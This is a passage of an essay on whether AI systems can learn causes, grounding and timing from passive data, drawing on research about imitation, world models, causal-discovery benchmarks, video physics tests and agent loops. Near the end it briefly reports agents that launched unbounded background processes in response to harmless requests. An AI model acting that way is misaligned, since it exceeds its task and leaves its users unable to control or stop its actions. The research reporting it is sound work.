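The same thing can happen in conversation. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that doesn't know the menu. It guesses that there are cheeseburgers, then predicts its next sentence from text that includes this guess, as if the guess came from someone who had read the menu.

The error disappears if the model can see what the expert knew. Once the model knows where the prize is, its choice of box provides no further information, and the two calculations agree. Observations that reveal the hidden fact indirectly work almost as well, so an assistant that can see the menu should avoid the error. Another remedy is counterfactual teaching, in which the model makes its own choices during training and experiences the results, while the expert says at each step what he would have done. Learning from reward also avoids the error, since a model that opens boxes itself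 finds frogs in half of them.

A fixed set of recordings is harder to repair. If the model opens box 2 where the expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that begins with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize may have been somewhere else that day. Ortega and colleagues stress that the problem remains even if the recordings include every possible sequence of events, so a shortage of data is not the cause. They conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions".

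### Learning how to experiment from other people's experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that passive learning could achieve more than these arguments suggest. They asked whether a machine could learn to do science by reading about past experiments and then perform new ones.

In the main task, a program creates a new causal network in every round, linking five variables called A to E. The learner has five steps to experiment. In each step, it sets a variable to a high or low value and sees how the others respond. The program then names one variable, and the learner has to make it as large as possible. An expert program generated the training records by testing every variable in turn and using the results to choose the best action. During training, the learner only imitated these records, much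 as a text generator imitates text, and ran no experiments of its own.

Lampinen's team used training records in which variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly, although shared causes could make the two correlate. In the test networks, D was the strongest influence on E. A learner that had memorized which variables affect E would have failed, but the team's learner earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal strategy significantly more closely than any of four shortcuts, such as repeating whichever experiment had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. In a version with ten variables and a cue showing which five were relevant, it also learned to test only those five, including in combinations that were not in its training data.

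The learner still had to intervene at test time. When the researchers replaced the experiments with a period of watching the network run undisturbed, performance fell sharply, though it stayed above that of a learner with no such period. The hierarchy theorem would lead one to expect this, because the learner got its method from the records but had to get the facts about each new network from interventions. The learner also did better when the records were more varied. The main experiment used 1,277 network shapes. With 428, the learner coped less well with new networks, and with 195 it did poorly.

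These results are consistent with the prize-and-frog argument. The records of Lampinen's expert included its experiments, so they contained the evidence behind its later choices. The expert with the boxes acted on private information that the records left out. How much a generator can learn from records of people's actions therefore depends on how often those records also include the information people acted on.

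The team also tested Chinchilla, a 2022 language model that had learned only by predicting text. In this game, objects differ in colour, shape and texture, and the player wins by picking the object that is unique in whichever respect currently counts. The player can first alter some objects and see which choices are rewarded. The researchers gave Chinchilla four worked examples in which only two of the three respects ever counted, then tested it on the third. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers also helped it considerably by selecting the best of ten sets of examples for each test. The experiment is too old to show what current models can do, but it remains useful because Chinchilla had no reinforcement learning, so any ability it had to experiment came from text.

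### Why text is more than observation

Pearl (2018) lists seven tasks beyond the reach of systems that learn associations. In a passage that Lampinen and colleagues quote, he argues that a system which only optimizes some property of its data stays at the level of seeing. Lampinen and colleagues reply that passive data need not be observational, since it can include the results of experiments. If the hospital ran a trial and published its figures of 70% and 60%, the report would contain the answer to a question of doing, and a text generator could learn that answer by predicting the next word. The web has many such reports, from scientific articles to programmers' accounts of how they tracked down a bug.

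Text also contains explanations, which can supply what the raw data lack, as the analyst's knowledge that severity came before treatment did. In another of Lampinen's experiments, the winning object during training was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the results could not show which of these features mattered. Some learners also had to predict explanations that mentioned only shape. When the researchers later separated the three features, these learners chose by shape.

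Critics call language models "causal parrots", meaning that they repeat causal facts from their training text but can't work out new ones. Repeating facts would be enough to answer questions about aspirin, but not about a system that no one has described. Lampinen's learners did more than repeat facts when they used a causal link missing from their training. However, their networks were small and tidy, and text on the web leaves out far more of people's reasons than the expert's records did.

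### What an agent must know to cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that keeps making good decisions under a wide enough range of changed conditions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The closer its decisions are to the best possible, the more accurate the model must be.

The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent bets on whether a patient has an infection. Before each bet, a tester cures a random fraction q of the patients and tells the agent what q is. If a share p of patients had the infection originally, the best policy is to bet on infection as long as (1 − q) × p is above ½. If the agent switches its bet at q = 0.375, the tester can infer that p is 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. If the agent bets on fever instead, and its bets change when the tester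 cures infections, its policy reflects that infection causes fever. With enough interventions of this kind, the tester can reconstruct the whole causal network behind the outcome.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She can't make random decisions to see what happens. To keep judging who is most at risk, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Any medical AI that could do the same would need similar knowledge.

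The theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant variable, which is a demanding condition. It also covers only decisions, such as diagnoses, that do not alter the thing being judged. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the theorem to sequences of decisions that have such effects.

A sequel deals with agents that act. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to reach a wide range of goals with several steps must have learned to predict what its actions will do. A tester can again extract this knowledge, by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and seeing which it pursues. The error in each extracted probability is at most

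√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

P is the true probability that an action has a given result, n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can manage, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. For a result that happens half the time and a δ of 0.1, goals of 11 steps guarantee an error no larger than 0.24, and goals of 101 steps lower this limit to 0.07. Agents that only pursue immediate results are an exception, because they can choose the best action without knowing how likely any result is.

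This bears on Brooks's idea that a robot can do without a stored description of the world. A robot might have no explicit model, but if it can reach many distant goals, its behaviour must contain one implicitly. The 2025 proof assumed that the agent sees its whole environment and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

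These theorems leave open where the causal knowledge must come from. A defender of claim 2 can cite Richens and Everitt's warning that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. An opponent can reply that if a system trained on text stays reliable when conditions change, it must have acquired the causal knowledge somehow. The dispute then depends on how well actual systems handle causes they have not encountered before.

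### AI agents that look for causes

In 2026, several research groups tested AI agents by letting them experiment on systems with hidden causes. *CausaLab* (2026) generates a new system for every test, so an agent can't score well by repeating causal facts from its training.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) went further and gave the variables random names. The agent has to find the direct causes of an outcome and estimate how strong each one is. It has a fixed budget for observations and experiments, and experiments use up more of it. On a set of problems where effects simply add up, GPT-6 Astra identified exactly the right causes every time. Two other models that ran controlled experiments without prompting did so 60% and 53% of the time.

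Weaker agents tended to plan their experiments badly. If A affects B and B affects the outcome, changing A will change the outcome, so A will look like a direct cause unless the experimenter holds B steady. When Liu's team gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the results of controlled experiments, it found the right causes in 14 of 15 cases, compared with 9 when the experiments were uncontrolled. Three models that had never run controlled experiments began to do so when the prompt included a five-step procedure, and then scored 87%, 73% and 40%.

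Liu and colleagues attribute 94% of errors on these problems to poor experimental design, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 made most of the errors, and the count ignores what the agents could have learned from observation alone. When the team accounted for observations the agents had already collected, the share fell to 31%. In most of the remaining cases, the agent had enough data but never did the right calculation. A simple script that did the calculation found the exact causes in 296 of 300 trials without any experiments, because every relevant variable was visible, as if the hospital had recorded severity. In this setting, then, the agents failed at statistics more often than they reached the limits of observation.

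*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder problem in which some causes are hidden. Output has fallen in a greenhouse, a data centre or some other system, and the agent has 15 experiments to find a remedy among about 25 controls. The controls have realistic names, but the program assigns their effects at random, so background knowledge is a poor guide. To pass, an agent must recover at least 90% of the possible improvement and give a largely correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra passed 43% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all models with downloadable weights stayed below 4%.

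The two GPT-6 models tested a relevant control in the right direction about 90% of the time, but they tried a complete remedy in only about half of their attempts. The other attempts usually lacked a second control or the right dose. No model fixed more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes. Part of the difficulty was keeping track of results, since the agents normally saw only the latest one and their own notes. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 41% to 56% when it could see the full history. A script that ranked the controls by their correlation with output, then tested them, repaired nearly as many systems as the best agent but explained their causes poorly.

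Earlier models did worse against such scripts. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) scored agents on how accurately they mapped a causal network. A classical algorithm scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, slightly below the 23.6% for networks drawn at random.

Experimenting clearly helps. In a part of ACED that asks specific causal questions, Claude Opus 5.5 got 49% right by guessing and up to 94% when it could collect data and intervene, although the guessing score comes from a larger set of questions. But these agents have tools and have usually been trained with reinforcement learning, so only the older Chinchilla result isolates what text alone can teach.

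### How much of claim 2 survives

Claim 2 does not follow from claim 1, because the records that text generators learn from include other people's interventions. People rely on such records too. Hardly anyone who knows that smoking causes lung cancer learned it through their own actions. A cat will never know it, even though it has experience of acting and being acted on.

Generators without tools have no way to establish causes that nobody has investigated or written down, including the causes of what is happening in a particular place today. The claim probably fits image generators better than text generators, since pictures seldom come with the results of a trial. It fits AI agents least, because they can intervene, though only on what their tools reach and so far with very uneven skill. If a boiler keeps going out at night, a text generator can list the usual causes and suggest which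 valve to close first, but someone has to close the valve and see whether the boiler stays lit.

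## How much of the physical world text and images carry

A text generator can explain why a boiler keeps going out, although it had no contact with boilers in pre-training. Some critics doubt that it knows about causes, and also deny that the word "boiler" in its answer is about boilers at all. The second objection concerns grounding, the connection between a symbol or internal state and the thing it is about.

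In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, which asks how the symbols inside a computer could mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who read them. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would face the same problem. The entry for "horse" leads only to other characters, whose entries lead to still more characters, and never to an actual horse. Harnad proposed tying symbols to the senses. He was criticizing software that followed written rules, and he hoped neural networks would provide the connection to the senses. Text generators are neural networks, but their pre-training is closer to reading the dictionary.

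### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, used a thought experiment to turn the problem into an argument about language models. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

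"Climbing towards NLU" imagines an octopus that learns the patterns in messages between two people, A and B, and then answers A in B's place. The octopus copes with small talk. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that. But when A is being chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send.

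The argument behind the story has three premises and two conclusions.

1. Meaning is a link between words and something outside language.
2. A system trained only to predict text gets the words without the link.
3. Patterns among the words do not contain enough information to recover the link.
4. So the system does not learn meaning.
5. So a sensitive enough test will expose it.

Bender and Koller make the first premise precise by treating meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression, such as "Open the window!", and i is an intent that a speaker can use it to convey, such as wanting the listener to open a particular window. On their account, understanding an expression means working out i from e.

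Bender and Koller limit their argument to pre-training on text, which the second premise describes. They allow that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, for example. But they say nobody should expect a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any examples of programs running, to work out what a program will do. Colleagues pointed out that this code includes tests stating what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller replied that a learner able to recognize such tests would have partial grounding. By this standard, learning from running their own programs gives generators some grounding for code, but not for physical objects such as coconuts.

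The dispute is mainly about the third premise. Bender and Koller say the amount of text is irrelevant, because the octopus can listen for as long as it likes. But the kind of text matters too. Two castaways have no reason to tell each other what a coconut is, whereas the web is full of botany, recipes and instructions written for strangers. Bender and Koller also argue that children do not pick up a language from television, citing Dutch children who chose to watch German programmes and did not learn German. This is good evidence about children, but no child has been exposed to as much language as GPT-3, which trained on the equivalent of 20,000 years of human reading.

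Later results count against the prediction in step 5. In 2019, when Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, an early text generator, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023, models often gave plausible answers to questions like how to build a coconut catapult. Bender and Koller had argued that people constantly have new things to say, so a system without meaning would need to memorize endless replies. Text generators turned out to handle new requests without doing so. Step 4 could still be true, since Bender and Koller also argued that readers supply the meaning of whatever the octopus sends, but a failure to give useful answers can no longer be the evidence for it.

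### Whether thinking and referring need senses

A broader argument holds that language models cannot think because thought requires senses and they have none. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) rejects the premise that thought requires senses. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never been able to sense anything but can judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. This seems conceivable, so he takes it to be possible unless something about the nature of thought rules it out. He considers several theories that might do so, including the views that all concepts derive from the senses and that all thinking involves the body. In each case he finds much better evidence that the claim is true of some concepts or thinking than of all. Chalmers calls his case brisk rather than decisive, and someone who believes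 that even the concept of two has a sensory basis can resist it.

Chalmers also accepts that a thinker without senses would have limits. It could not fully grasp concepts such as red, painful or loud, or actions such as dancing. He compares it to Mary, who learns the science of colour in a black-and-white room in a well-known thought experiment. Adding language would help considerably. A thinker that read enough sentences about Barack Obama could think about him, because those sentences came partly from contact with him. Chalmers argues that language models' lack of senses does not show that they can't think, but he does not claim that they do.

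Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that writers use "grounding" for at least five things. A word can connect to sensations and movements, to other words, to an understanding shared by two speakers, to a database, or to the thing itself. Only the last, which they call referential grounding, solves the problem of how words defined by other words come to be about things in the world. Harnad's own solution does not, because connecting the word "horse" to a mental picture of a horse leaves open what makes the picture about horses.

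They illustrate this with an imaginary brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does. A network trained on millions of these lifelong recordings could predict the next few seconds of someone's experience. Its data would be far richer than text and would even include the commands to the muscles, but it would still be predicting records made by other people. Rich sensory data are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for reference.

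According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, an internal state must meet two conditions to refer to something. It must carry information about that thing, and evolution or training must have kept the state because that information was useful. The information can come through a long chain. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the term from others. Text generators add another link to that chain. The second condition explains how a representation can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire, but it has no function, so it cannot misrepresent fire.

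Predicting the next token mostly gives a network the job of matching text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training can give it the job of matching the world, when people reward accurate answers. This is open to question, because raters reward what they believe, and some of that is false. The philosopher Florin Cojocariu agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but argues in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (2026) that the problem remains unsolved. Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post about their paper, objects that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller to guide successful behaviour. If those states count as referring to the world, reference is a modest achievement. Coelho Mollo and Millière can largely accept this, because they say that having states about the world does not require a mind or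 any understanding.

The debate is about three separate things a generator might lack, and evidence that it lacks one is not evidence that it lacks the others. It might lack sensory content, such as the feel of a boiler's heat. It might lack physical regularities, such as how the boiler's pressure falls when someone opens a valve. Or it might lack reference, in which case its word "boiler" does not refer to boilers.

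### How models and people rate words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares people's ratings of words with ratings from language models. It is the largest direct test of sensory content. The human ratings came from existing surveys, in which 829 people had rated words for qualities such as pleasantness and size, and 3,500 had rated how much they experience what the words refer to through each sense and part of the body. The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which had trained on text, and to GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which had also trained on images. The main comparison covered about 4,442 words, including "flower" and "justice".

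They then asked whether a model's ratings differed more from an individual person's ratings than another person's did. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no good evidence that the model's ratings differed more.

| Kind of scale | Example | GPT-4 | The other three models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | How exciting is it? | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses | How much do people experience it by smell? | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
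| Movement | How much do people experience it with their legs? | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

For smell, the average agreement between GPT-3.5 and a person was 2.3 standard deviations lower than the agreement between two people, and PaLM 2's was 4.9 lower. For touch, the gaps were 1.3 and 4.0. Xu and colleagues also compared patterns across several scales at once, because a single scale can make different things look alike. People rate both pasta and roses as strong-smelling, for example, but think of pasta as more like noodles. On this measure, the models again matched people best on the scales not tied to the body. The GPT models did worst on movement, while the Google models did about equally badly on the senses and movement.

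The models trained on images generally matched people's ratings better, especially on scales that people associate with vision. The strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2. GPT-4 also improved on touch, where its ratings were closer to a typical person's than another person's were. This could mean that pictures carry information about texture. However, GPT-4 also nearly matched people on taste, which people's ratings barely connect with vision, while Gemini remained far behind on touch despite its image training. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its image training, so comparing them cannot show how much the images contributed.

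Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results on movement. People may seldom describe their movements in writing, or concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. If the first reason is right, better records of movement would improve the results.

The models at first replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. A good score therefore shows only knowledge about people's sensory experience, which someone without a sense of smell could also have. The models date from 2023, but the later DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4.

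Qiu (2025) reports that concepts learned only by predicting language match human judgements and align closely with patterns of brain activity. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two psychological experiments on 21 models, asking them to list properties of concepts, and found a large and consistent difference between models and people in how they ground abstract concepts. It also found internal features in two Gemma 3 models related to the senses, bodily states and social life. A model may therefore represent a link between a concept and the body, yet answer without using that link as people do.

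### What people born blind know about colour

People who have never seen colour are a useful comparison because they learn about it largely from what others say. In a 2021 study, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to call bananas yellow or stop signs red. But the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both thought two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do.

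Text also carries the relations between colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour names with their numerical codes, such as red with 255, 0, 0 (full red light and no green or blue). GPT-3 then produced good codes for other colour names. A system can therefore learn that red is closer to orange than to green without having seen any of these colours.

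Blind people can understand colour without vision, but they also have touch, smell and other people around them, so their example does not show that language alone is enough. It does weaken the inference that lacking a sensation means lacking knowledge of the regularities associated with it. Someone who has never seen red can still work out that two stop signs are probably the same colour.

### A game board and a city map

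Researchers can also test what a generator has learned by looking for an internal model of the thing its training data describe. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for one in a network trained on Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip their opponent's. They trained the network on lists of moves, such as F5, D6, C3, without showing it a board or the rules. They then used a second, smaller network to predict from the first network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The predictions were wrong about 2% of the time, compared with about 26% when the first network was untrained.

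That result alone shows only that the information was present, so the researchers altered the network's activity to flip a disc on its internal board. The predicted moves changed to suit the new position, which showed that the network was using the board to predict moves.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks almost always proposed a legal next turn and found valid routes between new pairs of places. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' directions, it contained streets that do not exist, including some that would have to pass over others. Unexpected turns at about 1% of steps reduced one network's share of valid routes from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

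The city network did well on ordinary journeys even though its internal map was inaccurate, so good performance on familiar tasks is weak evidence of a good internal model. This is compatible with the theorem that an agent able to reach a wide range of goals must have learned a world model, because the network failed when conditions changed. Variety in the training records seems to matter, as it did for Lampinen's learners. Vafa's team found that networks trained on random moves tended to form more accurate models, perhaps because sensible players and drivers leave most possible moves untried.

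Patel and Pavlick found that GPT-3 had some flexibility with directions in a small world of text grids, where the position of one character showed a direction such as left or north. After a few examples, it could name directions in new grids, even when the researchers rotated the whole world, but smaller models could not.

Coelho Mollo and Millière caution that a matching structure does not establish reference, because almost any two sets of things can be mapped onto each other in some way. A network's colour map, for example, could match many other systems with the same layout. But in a 2026 blog post on the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they tentatively suggest that the board-game networks may meet their conditions for reference without any later training. The initial training kept the internal board because tracking the real position helped to predict moves.

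There is also evidence that networks trained on text and those trained on images arrive at similar structures. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that a simple linear conversion from a vision network's output to a language model's input is often enough for the language model to write accurate captions. These results suggest that Bender and Koller's octopus, which could not pick out a coconut placed in front of it, might learn to do so with surprisingly little training if it were given a new eye.

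### Physics tests for video generators

Video records much that people leave out of writing, such as how fast a cup falls and which way the water in it spills. If training on video were enough to learn physical regularities, the videos that generators produce should follow them.

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 experiments for *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, shooting each one twice from three angles. In one experiment, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes. The generator receives the first three seconds of video, or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a description of the scene. It then has to produce the next five seconds. In a correct continuation, the dominoes fall as far as the duck and the rest stay standing.

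The score, called Physics-IQ, combines four comparisons with the real film. They measure where things move, when they move, how much movement there is, and how closely the pixels match. For the first of these, a program marks every part of the picture where something moved and calculates:

overlap = area that moves in both videos / area that moves in either video

Suppose movement covers 100 squares of the real film and 80 squares of the generated one, and 60 of those squares are the same in both. The overlap is 60 / (100 + 80 − 60), or 0.5. Two real films of the same experiment also differ slightly, so the benchmark counts the overlap between them as 100%. If that overlap is 0.8, a generated film with an overlap of 0.5 scores 0.5 / 0.8, or about 63%, on this part of the test.

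In a physics test of video generators by Motamed's team, the best system scored 29.5% overall. Realistic-looking videos were no more likely to be physically accurate. The systems got some experiments right, which suggests that they may learn certain physical principles by watching. The test did not compare them with systems that had learned by acting, so it cannot show whether passive learning caused the failures.

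In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found unclear descriptions for 69 of the benchmark's 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59. One description said that a paintbrush was on a rotating platform, when the brush itself was rotating on a still platform. They corrected these faults, adapted the instructions to each generator and gave every experiment equal weight. When they ran six newer systems, including Sora 2, the rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.46, which means that roughly a quarter of the pairs swapped places. Small differences in score on the original test are therefore not very reliable, but its main finding does not depend on them.

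Two other tests from 2026 still found frequent errors. *Physics Question Scene Graph* breaks each request into questions about whether the right objects appear, do the right things and obey physics. Sora 2 scored 0.95 out of 1 for objects, 0.75 for actions and 0.69 for physics. Veo 3 scored 0.98, 0.78 and 0.68. The physics scores are not directly comparable with the earlier 29.5%, which measured how well generated video matched a particular film.

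In *Physion-Eval* (2026), human experts found visible mistakes in contact, force, timing or causality in 83.3% of third-person videos and 93.5% of first-person videos from leading generators. The test uses scenes chosen for their clear physical interactions, so the rate for ordinary videos could be lower. The paper also found that AI models often explained mistakes wrongly or placed them at the wrong moment, which is a reason to be cautious about automatic scoring such as that in *Physics Question Scene Graph*.

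All these tests measure production as well as knowledge. Most people could say where the dominoes will stop, but very few could paint every frame of the fall. A generator might also have learned a regularity and still fail to draw its effects consistently. Measurement is improving but far from settled. *PVBench* (October 2026) still describes the physical plausibility of generated video as poorly measured. It breaks plausibility into 46 measurements and uses 600 requests, almost a third of them involving robots.

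### What images, video and robot data have added

Sensory content has grown most clearly for vision, as systems that take in pictures get shapes and colours directly instead of through descriptions. Microphones give systems direct access to sound, but smell and taste still reach most generators only as words. Chalmers adds that data may not be enough, since fully grasping red may require the experience of seeing it, and nobody knows whether these systems have any experience. He also found that pictures added surprisingly little to tasks set in words. The text-only and image versions of GPT-4 got similar results on law exams and other standardized tests.

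Video has supplied some of the missing physical regularities, but not all of them. A film shows a hand closing on a cup but not how hard it grips, and *Physion-Eval* lists contact and force among the common mistakes. Robot data could help with what cameras miss. Recordings from a robot's joints include the movements that, according to Xu's first explanation, people seldom describe.

Images and video have done less for reference than one might expect. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard, text generators rewarded for accuracy may already achieve reference, while an image generator that has learned only patterns of pixels may not. Attaching a language model to a robot doesn't help either if a separate program controls all the movement. Coelho Mollo and Millière see more promise in systems such as Gemini Robotics, whose training combines pictures, language, the position of the robot's own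 body and the actions it takes. Some of the network's internal states then survive training because they help the robot succeed. If such a robot reaches for a cup and misses, its internal representation of the cup's position has failed to serve that purpose.

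## Time and rhythm in living bodies and in computers

If the cup is rolling off a table, a robot also has to reach it before it falls. Claim 3 of the critique, that generators stand outside the rhythms of living bodies, is partly about this kind of timing, but writers use it to mean at least three different things.

Some writers on time and rhythm in living bodies mean the real-time coupling of body and world, in which both keep changing, each affects the other, and a correct response that comes too late is useless. Others mean brain rhythms, the electrical oscillations that span large parts of a nervous system and continue even when nothing outside is urgent. Segall means a lineage's evolved attunement to weather, magnetic fields and ecological cues.

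A system can have real-time coupling, brain rhythms or evolutionary attunement without having the other two. An industrial robot arm is closely coupled to a moving conveyor belt but has no brain rhythms, while a person in deep sleep has strong brain rhythms but is barely coupled to the room. Evolutionary attunement consists largely of stored information about when and where things happen, and a computer with a clock, a compass and weather records already has some of it. The harder arguments concern real-time coupling, which Anil Seth emphasizes, and brain rhythms, which interest the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith.

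### Seth's argument from time

In an essay for Big Think, Seth describes landing at Madrid's airport, where an automated jet bridge kept approaching the plane, failing to dock and withdrawing. A worker eventually saw the problem and solved it. Engineers could add a monitor that detects when the bridge is failing, but the monitor might fail too, and so might a monitor of the monitor. Seth connects this regress with Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can always determine whether another algorithm will stop or run forever.

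He argues that people don't escape from loops by adding layers of monitoring, since most of us can manage only about three (knowing that we know that we know). He attributes their escape to the fact that living things are always close to falling apart. Under the second law of thermodynamics, disorder in an isolated system never decreases, so an organism has to keep taking in energy to maintain itself. It can't wait indefinitely, and this pressure helps it pick out what is relevant.

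In a classical computation, only the order of the steps matters. Seth points out that a microsecond or a million years could pass between two steps and the algorithm would be the same. He concludes that AI systems built on this kind of computation will always lack some of the intelligence that animals get from being what he calls "entimed".

### Whether the gaps between steps matter

Seth is right about algorithms. Long division gives the same answer whether someone works it out in a minute or a year. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of a text generator producing 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on a home graphics card. The text contains no record of the delay, so the model cannot distinguish these cases.

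Once a program controls something, however, the gaps affect what happens next. A cup that falls from a table 0.8 metres high reaches the floor after

t = √(2h/g) = √(2 × 0.8 / 9.8) ≈ 0.4 seconds

where h is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose a robot's program needs 0.1 seconds to work out where the cup will be, and the arm needs 0.2 seconds to get there. The robot catches the cup. On a slower chip, the same program might need 0.3 seconds, and the arm would arrive a tenth of a second late. The algorithm hasn't changed, but the cup is broken.

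A description of the algorithm alone leaves out something that matters for action. But Seth is comparing a physical organism with an abstract algorithm, and it would be fairer to compare the organism with the physical computer that runs the algorithm. That computer also exists in time, as he acknowledges when he says that it spends a great deal of energy correcting errors. Engineers can couple it to the world in real time by giving it a clock, a faster chip and a deadline, though this doesn't make it alive.

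### From Turing's proof to a stuck machine

Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then use it to write another program, D. Given the text of any program, D uses H to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own text, H's output is about D itself, and D does the opposite. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

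This doesn't mean that any particular machine will get stuck, or that nobody could tell if it did. A checker can be right about most programs and return "don't know" for the rest. Running a program for a given number of steps also always shows whether it stops within that number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a hard limit on the steps an agent may take, such as 50 per task. An agent with this limit always stops, though sometimes just before it would have succeeded.

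The same guide describes a test for loops. A program computes a short code, or hash, for each action, and it reports a loop if

hash(action i) = hash(action j) and j − i ≤ W

for some earlier step i and later step j, where W is the number of steps to look back. With W set to 5, an agent that runs the same command at steps 12 and 15 triggers the test. Mistakes are possible in both directions. An agent that keeps checking whether a download has finished is repeating itself for a good reason, and one that changes a single word in a hopeless search each time escapes notice. But neither this test nor the worker in Madrid had to solve Turing's problem. The worker only had to see that the bridge was getting nowhere.

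A simple timer also ends the regress of monitors, because it can switch the bridge off after three attempts without a model of the bridge. This would still leave the passengers on the plane. The more serious part of Seth's argument is that a stuck system has to find something better to do, and Turing's proof has no bearing on that.

Being alive doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid getting stuck in a loop, either. Army ants that lose the trail sometimes follow one another in a circle until many of them die. Seth limits his claim to intelligent animals. Ants need to stay alive just as much, so this limit suggests that intelligence makes the difference. He also lists human exceptions, including repetitive behaviour after frontal lobe damage, obsessive-compulsive disorder and some addictions. He thinks these support his argument because they are disturbances of normal function. But the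 people affected have living bodies that resist decay like anyone else's, so something more specific must be failing.

### Loops in current AI agents

AI agents do get stuck. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted how often an agent made identical tool calls for at least three turns in a row. One model did this in 12.4% of its test runs and another in 28.9%. The model with the higher rate tended to return to plans that had already failed, while the other more often gave up.

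*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) found that success rates fell as loops became more common (correlation −0.69). Moderate noise in the model's perceptions was associated with fewer loops and more success. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a little randomness may help a system without a metabolism escape a loop.

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents with access to email, a chat service and files fell into long, wasteful conversations. They also responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition. The paper cites research that attributes loops in reasoning models to avoiding harder but correct actions and to self-reinforcing circular reasoning. It adds that newer models have in many cases overcome an older tendency to repeat text. Better training might correct these faults, but it could not remove the limit that Turing proved.

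Developers are responsible for some of the loops. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 places, in 47 projects, where an agent could repeat costly actions without an effective limit. In one project, the program called a model again whenever the model's output included another web search request. It also added each exchange to the text it sent back, so every round cost more than the last. Toolkits for building agents usually offer a step limit, but developers sometimes omit it or put it where it doesn't cover the loop. The scan looked for code that could run forever, so it does not show how often this happens in practice. It also left out agents that have a limit but make no progress, which are closer to Seth's jet bridge.

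### How well agents keep track of time

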